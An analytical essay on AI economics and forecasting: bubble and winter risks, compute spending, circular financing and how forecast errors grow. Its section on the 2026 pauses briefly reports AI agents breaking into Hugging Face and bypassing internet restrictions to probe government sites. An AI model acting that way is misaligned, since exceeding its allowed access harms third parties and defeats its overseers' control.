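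The cost of maintenance made most expert systems uneconomic. Customers now rent a model, and the developer pays to run and replace it. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, which implies a rise from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion. Revenue rose about 13-fold, so this spending fell from roughly $1.70 to 57 cents for each dollar of revenue, although the ratio worsened in the third quarter.

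XCON was one of the few expert systems with a well-documented use outside demonstrations. The best evidence that today's models are useful is that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But that doesn't show the customers are profiting from the models. Companies in the 1980s also paid for AI before they knew whether it was worth the money, and some of today's customers may not know yet.

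### A new winter, or a bubble?

By November 2026 many commentators thought the collapse had begun. NDTV Profit's *The AI Trade is Done* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq share index was about 18 per cent below its recent high, and that shares in companies that do little besides AI were down 53 per cent on average. Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026) called the plunge "a good beginning".

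Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, gives the main economic reason to expect worse. Marcus (2026) argues in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that the leading companies use similar methods and data, so none can keep a lead for long and they have to compete on price. Meanwhile, each generation of models costs more to train. He cites a report that the Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop, and studies in which companies got little return from using AI.

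The second reason is circular financing. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a company that spends the money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's sales rise by $10 billion although no outside customer has paid for anything. If Nvidia stops investing, it also loses the sales, and its shares fall, which makes further investment harder. Marcus's *Game over, man?* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Nvidia's interim chief executive would probably rein in such deals.

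AI companies have also promised to spend money that they don't yet earn. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing, and $69.8 billion of that falls due in the year after September 2026. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level for a year, it would earn $67.8 billion, so it needs to keep growing just to pay for its computers. It has warned investors that some of its suppliers may be unable to raise the money for the chips they have promised.

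OpenAI is in a weaker position. The Fakti.bg opinion column *A Financial AI Apocalypse Is Looming* puts the company's third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the previous quarter. The loss grew but shrank relative to sales, so these results can be used to support either optimism or pessimism.

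The case against a bubble is that AI companies have real customers and earnings. NDTV Profit expects funding to dry up in 2027, but it concedes that AI companies' earnings have jumped and that Nvidia's shares are cheaper relative to earnings than those of many Indian IT companies. It expects the companies that survive to become something like utilities. A crash of that kind can ruin investors without ending the technology, just as the number of people online kept growing after the internet bubble burst in 2000.

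The comparison with the 1980s suggests that AI companies are unlikely to lose most of their customers but could easily lose much of their outside funding. Losing that funding would hurt capability more than it did in 1987, because the computing power used for AI now grows mostly through higher spending.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in 2026 for safety reasons. OpenAI concluded in July that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had then paused some reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had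 paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), the company would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

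The August pauses were too short to have a visible effect on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-6 Astra's September score was on the earlier trend. At 15 points a year, two weeks of lost progress is 0.6 points, and Epoch AI's scores for one older model have differed by 0.4 points between editions. On METR's measure, two weeks changes a horizon by about 8 per cent if horizons double every four months, which is far less than the uncertainty in the latest models' horizons.

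The September pause could have a larger effect, but the index readings to September came too early to show it. A six-month halt would reduce a company's progress by about 7.5 points. Even that might not affect the trend in the best score, since a rival could take the lead. Only a pause that covered all the leading companies would reliably slow that trend, and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown had not produced one by November. According to The Standard, Anthropic was also considering requiring people to review some research and development decisions, which would slow automated research slightly but continuously.

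### Adding a winter to the forecast

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, and the target is a working month of 167 hours. Reaching the target takes 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 24 months if it doubles every seven, roughly the rate METR found for 2019 to 2025.

AI is about 70 years old and has had one or two winters, which suggests a risk of 1.4 to 2.9 per cent a year. If the risk r is the same every year, the chance that at least one winter begins within T years is

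1 − e^(−rT).

The historical rates give a 2 to 6 per cent chance that a winter begins before the target. A forecaster worried by the events of November might use a rate of 10 per cent a year, which raises the chance to between 11 and 18 per cent.

The table shows how this changes the date. It assumes that the doubling time is equally likely to be anywhere between four and seven months, that a winter stops progress completely for six years (the length of each past winter by Wikipedia's dates), and that at most one winter occurs.

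| Yearly risk of a winter | Chance of one before the target | Median arrival | 90 per cent chance of arrival by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.6 months | 23 months |
| 1.4% | 2% | 18.7 months | 23 months |
| 2.9% | 4% | 18.8 months | 23 months |
| 10% | 14% | 19.4 months | 89 months |

Allowing for a winter delays even the worried forecaster's median date by only about three weeks, because in most cases the models reach the target before any winter starts. But it moves the date by which arrival is 90 per cent likely from under two years away to more than seven. A forecast that gives only the median date therefore leaves out nearly all the effect of a possible winter.

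Longer forecasts also carry a greater risk of a winter. The worried forecaster would put the chance of a winter before the trend reaches a working year of 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings away, at 21 to 33 per cent. Even at the historical rates, the chance of a winter before Kurzweil's singularity in 2045 is 24 to 42 per cent.

### What counts as a winter

The yearly risk depends on what the forecaster counts as a winter. If a winter means a fall in both funding and interest across the field, only one qualifies on Haigh's evidence. He describes it as a two-decade slump, so his history implies more lost time than two short winters would. One winter of 20 years in 70 means an average loss of 3.4 months per year, compared with 2.1 months for two winters of six years each. A forecaster who takes the number of winters from Haigh and their length from Wikipedia would therefore understate the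 risk.

If a winter means a halt in measured capability, chess has had none, but the risk of one isn't zero. After s events in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of an event in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no halts in 70 years, that is 1/72, or about 1.4 per cent a year, roughly the same as counting one winter in those 70 years.

Counting booms instead of years gives a gloomier answer. AI had a boom in the 1960s and another in the 1980s. If both ended in winters, the rule gives a 3/4 chance that the present one will too. If only the second did, the chance is 1/2. Two booms are very little evidence, and the method doesn't give a date. A 1/2 chance spread over 20 years implies a risk of 3.5 per cent a year, and a 3/4 chance spread over ten years implies 14 per cent a year. The worried forecaster's 10 per cent is within that range.

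Counting years treats a quiet year like 2005 the same as one in which companies have made huge commitments and share prices are falling. Counting booms is better for someone forecasting in the middle of one, which is a reason to use a risk well above 3 per cent for the next few years. However, the complete halt in the table is probably too pessimistic, because existing chips would still run and researchers would still have ideas if funding collapsed.

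### If compute stops growing

In a more realistic interruption, compute stops growing but algorithms continue to improve. If algorithms supply 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons, as Tadepalli assumes, and the horizon would otherwise double every four months, a halt in compute growth would lengthen the doubling time to about nine months (4/0.46). A time horizon of one working month would then be about 29 months away instead of 14.

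Tadepalli credits the 46 per cent to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), but the figure isn't in the paper. He calculated it from one of the paper's results. Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had trained the models in each family by the same methods with different amounts of compute. On average, ten times the compute gave a horizon 2.8 times as long, though most of the horizons were estimates from other benchmarks.

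Whitfill and colleagues then worked out how fast compute and algorithms together must have improved to produce METR's trend, and subtracted the growth in compute. The remainder, which they credit to algorithms, is an improvement of about 3.5-fold a year, or 1.27 in natural logarithms. Tadepalli combined this with 4.5-fold growth in training compute:

1.27 / (1.27 + ln 4.5) = 1.27 / 2.77 ≈ 0.46

The uncertainty in the 1.27 figure gives a share of 31 to 71 per cent, and so a doubling time of 6 to 13 months. Two cross-checks with other data gave shares of 40 and 52 per cent.

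Applying the share to a four-month doubling time also creates a mismatch, because Whitfill and colleagues' figures together imply that horizons double about every 6.6 months, close to the older trend. The later speed-up could plausibly have come from better algorithms, with compute growing as before, since reasoning models rose around that time. If so, the same method would attribute about two-thirds of the progress to algorithms, and horizons would still double every six months after a halt in compute growth.

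The bigger question is whether algorithms would go on improving at the same rate. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms, E is the compute used for experiments, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore also halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and the horizon takes twice as long to double. If E stops growing, A still rises but its growth rate keeps falling, so the horizon would not keep doubling every nine months.

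The model assumes that no amount of human or AI labour can make up for missing compute, which rules out an intelligence explosion. Adding human researchers changes the result only slightly. In a rough calculation by Whitfill and colleagues, halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by 45 per cent instead of 50.

OpenAI's own spending projections, reported by *The Information* in September 2025, imply that the growth of compute will slow from about 2028. When the model uses these projections, a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and the same horizon at 80 per cent success is delayed by seven years. More distant targets are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown begins.

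The forecast already looks too late for nearer targets. It starts from a seven-month doubling time. If the horizon instead doubled every four months from the spring of 2026, it would reach one month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown began. A fall in spending in 2027 would remove that lead over the forecast.

### How errors grow with distance

Trends also drift off course without a winter. Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured this drift in *How predictable is technological progress?*. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polyester and beer, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically clear improvement.

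They tested their method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date without using later data. For each possible starting year, they took the average rate of change over the previous five years, extended it up to 20 years ahead and compared the forecast with the actual cost. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock. If m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend and τ is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

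τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from the shocks, which add up over time. The second comes from the error in the estimated trend, which moves the forecast further from the true trend every year. The table uses five years of data to apply the formula to transistors, whose cost fell by an average of 39 per cent a year.

| Years ahead | τ + τ²/5 | Typical error in cost | Equivalent error in the date |
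|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | Factor of 1.3 | 0.5 years |
| 5 | 10 | Factor of 2.1 | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 30 | Factor of 3.7 | 2.6 years |
| 20 | 100 | Factor of 11 | 4.8 years |

The forecast would still be useful with an elevenfold error, because on this trend the cost would fall 22,000-fold in 20 years. Across the 53 technologies, the actual errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so the shocks cancelled out less than the simplest version of the model assumes. Progress was also slightly slower than forecast at long range, though the evidence for this was clear only beyond 11 years.

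The selection of technologies makes trends look a little more reliable than they were. Farmer and Lafond used each full series to decide which technologies were improving, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have done. The 13 technologies they left out included nuclear electricity, whose cost rose.

Several of the series contain sudden changes of trend, and the measured errors include their effect. Adding a separate allowance for interruptions to a price forecast that uses these errors would therefore count part of the risk twice. In a follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts based on a product's actual total production did barely better than those based on time alone, and the two kinds of forecast usually missed in the same direction.

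AI time horizons are outside the range of this evidence. DNA sequencing improved fastest in the sample, with its cost falling by an average of 57 per cent a year. A horizon that doubles every four months grows about two and a half times as fast on a logarithmic scale, and technologies that improved faster in Farmer and Lafond's data were also less predictable. METR's series also covers only about seven years. If the formula applied to it, uncertainty about the slope would account for more than half of the expected squared error in a ten-year forecast.
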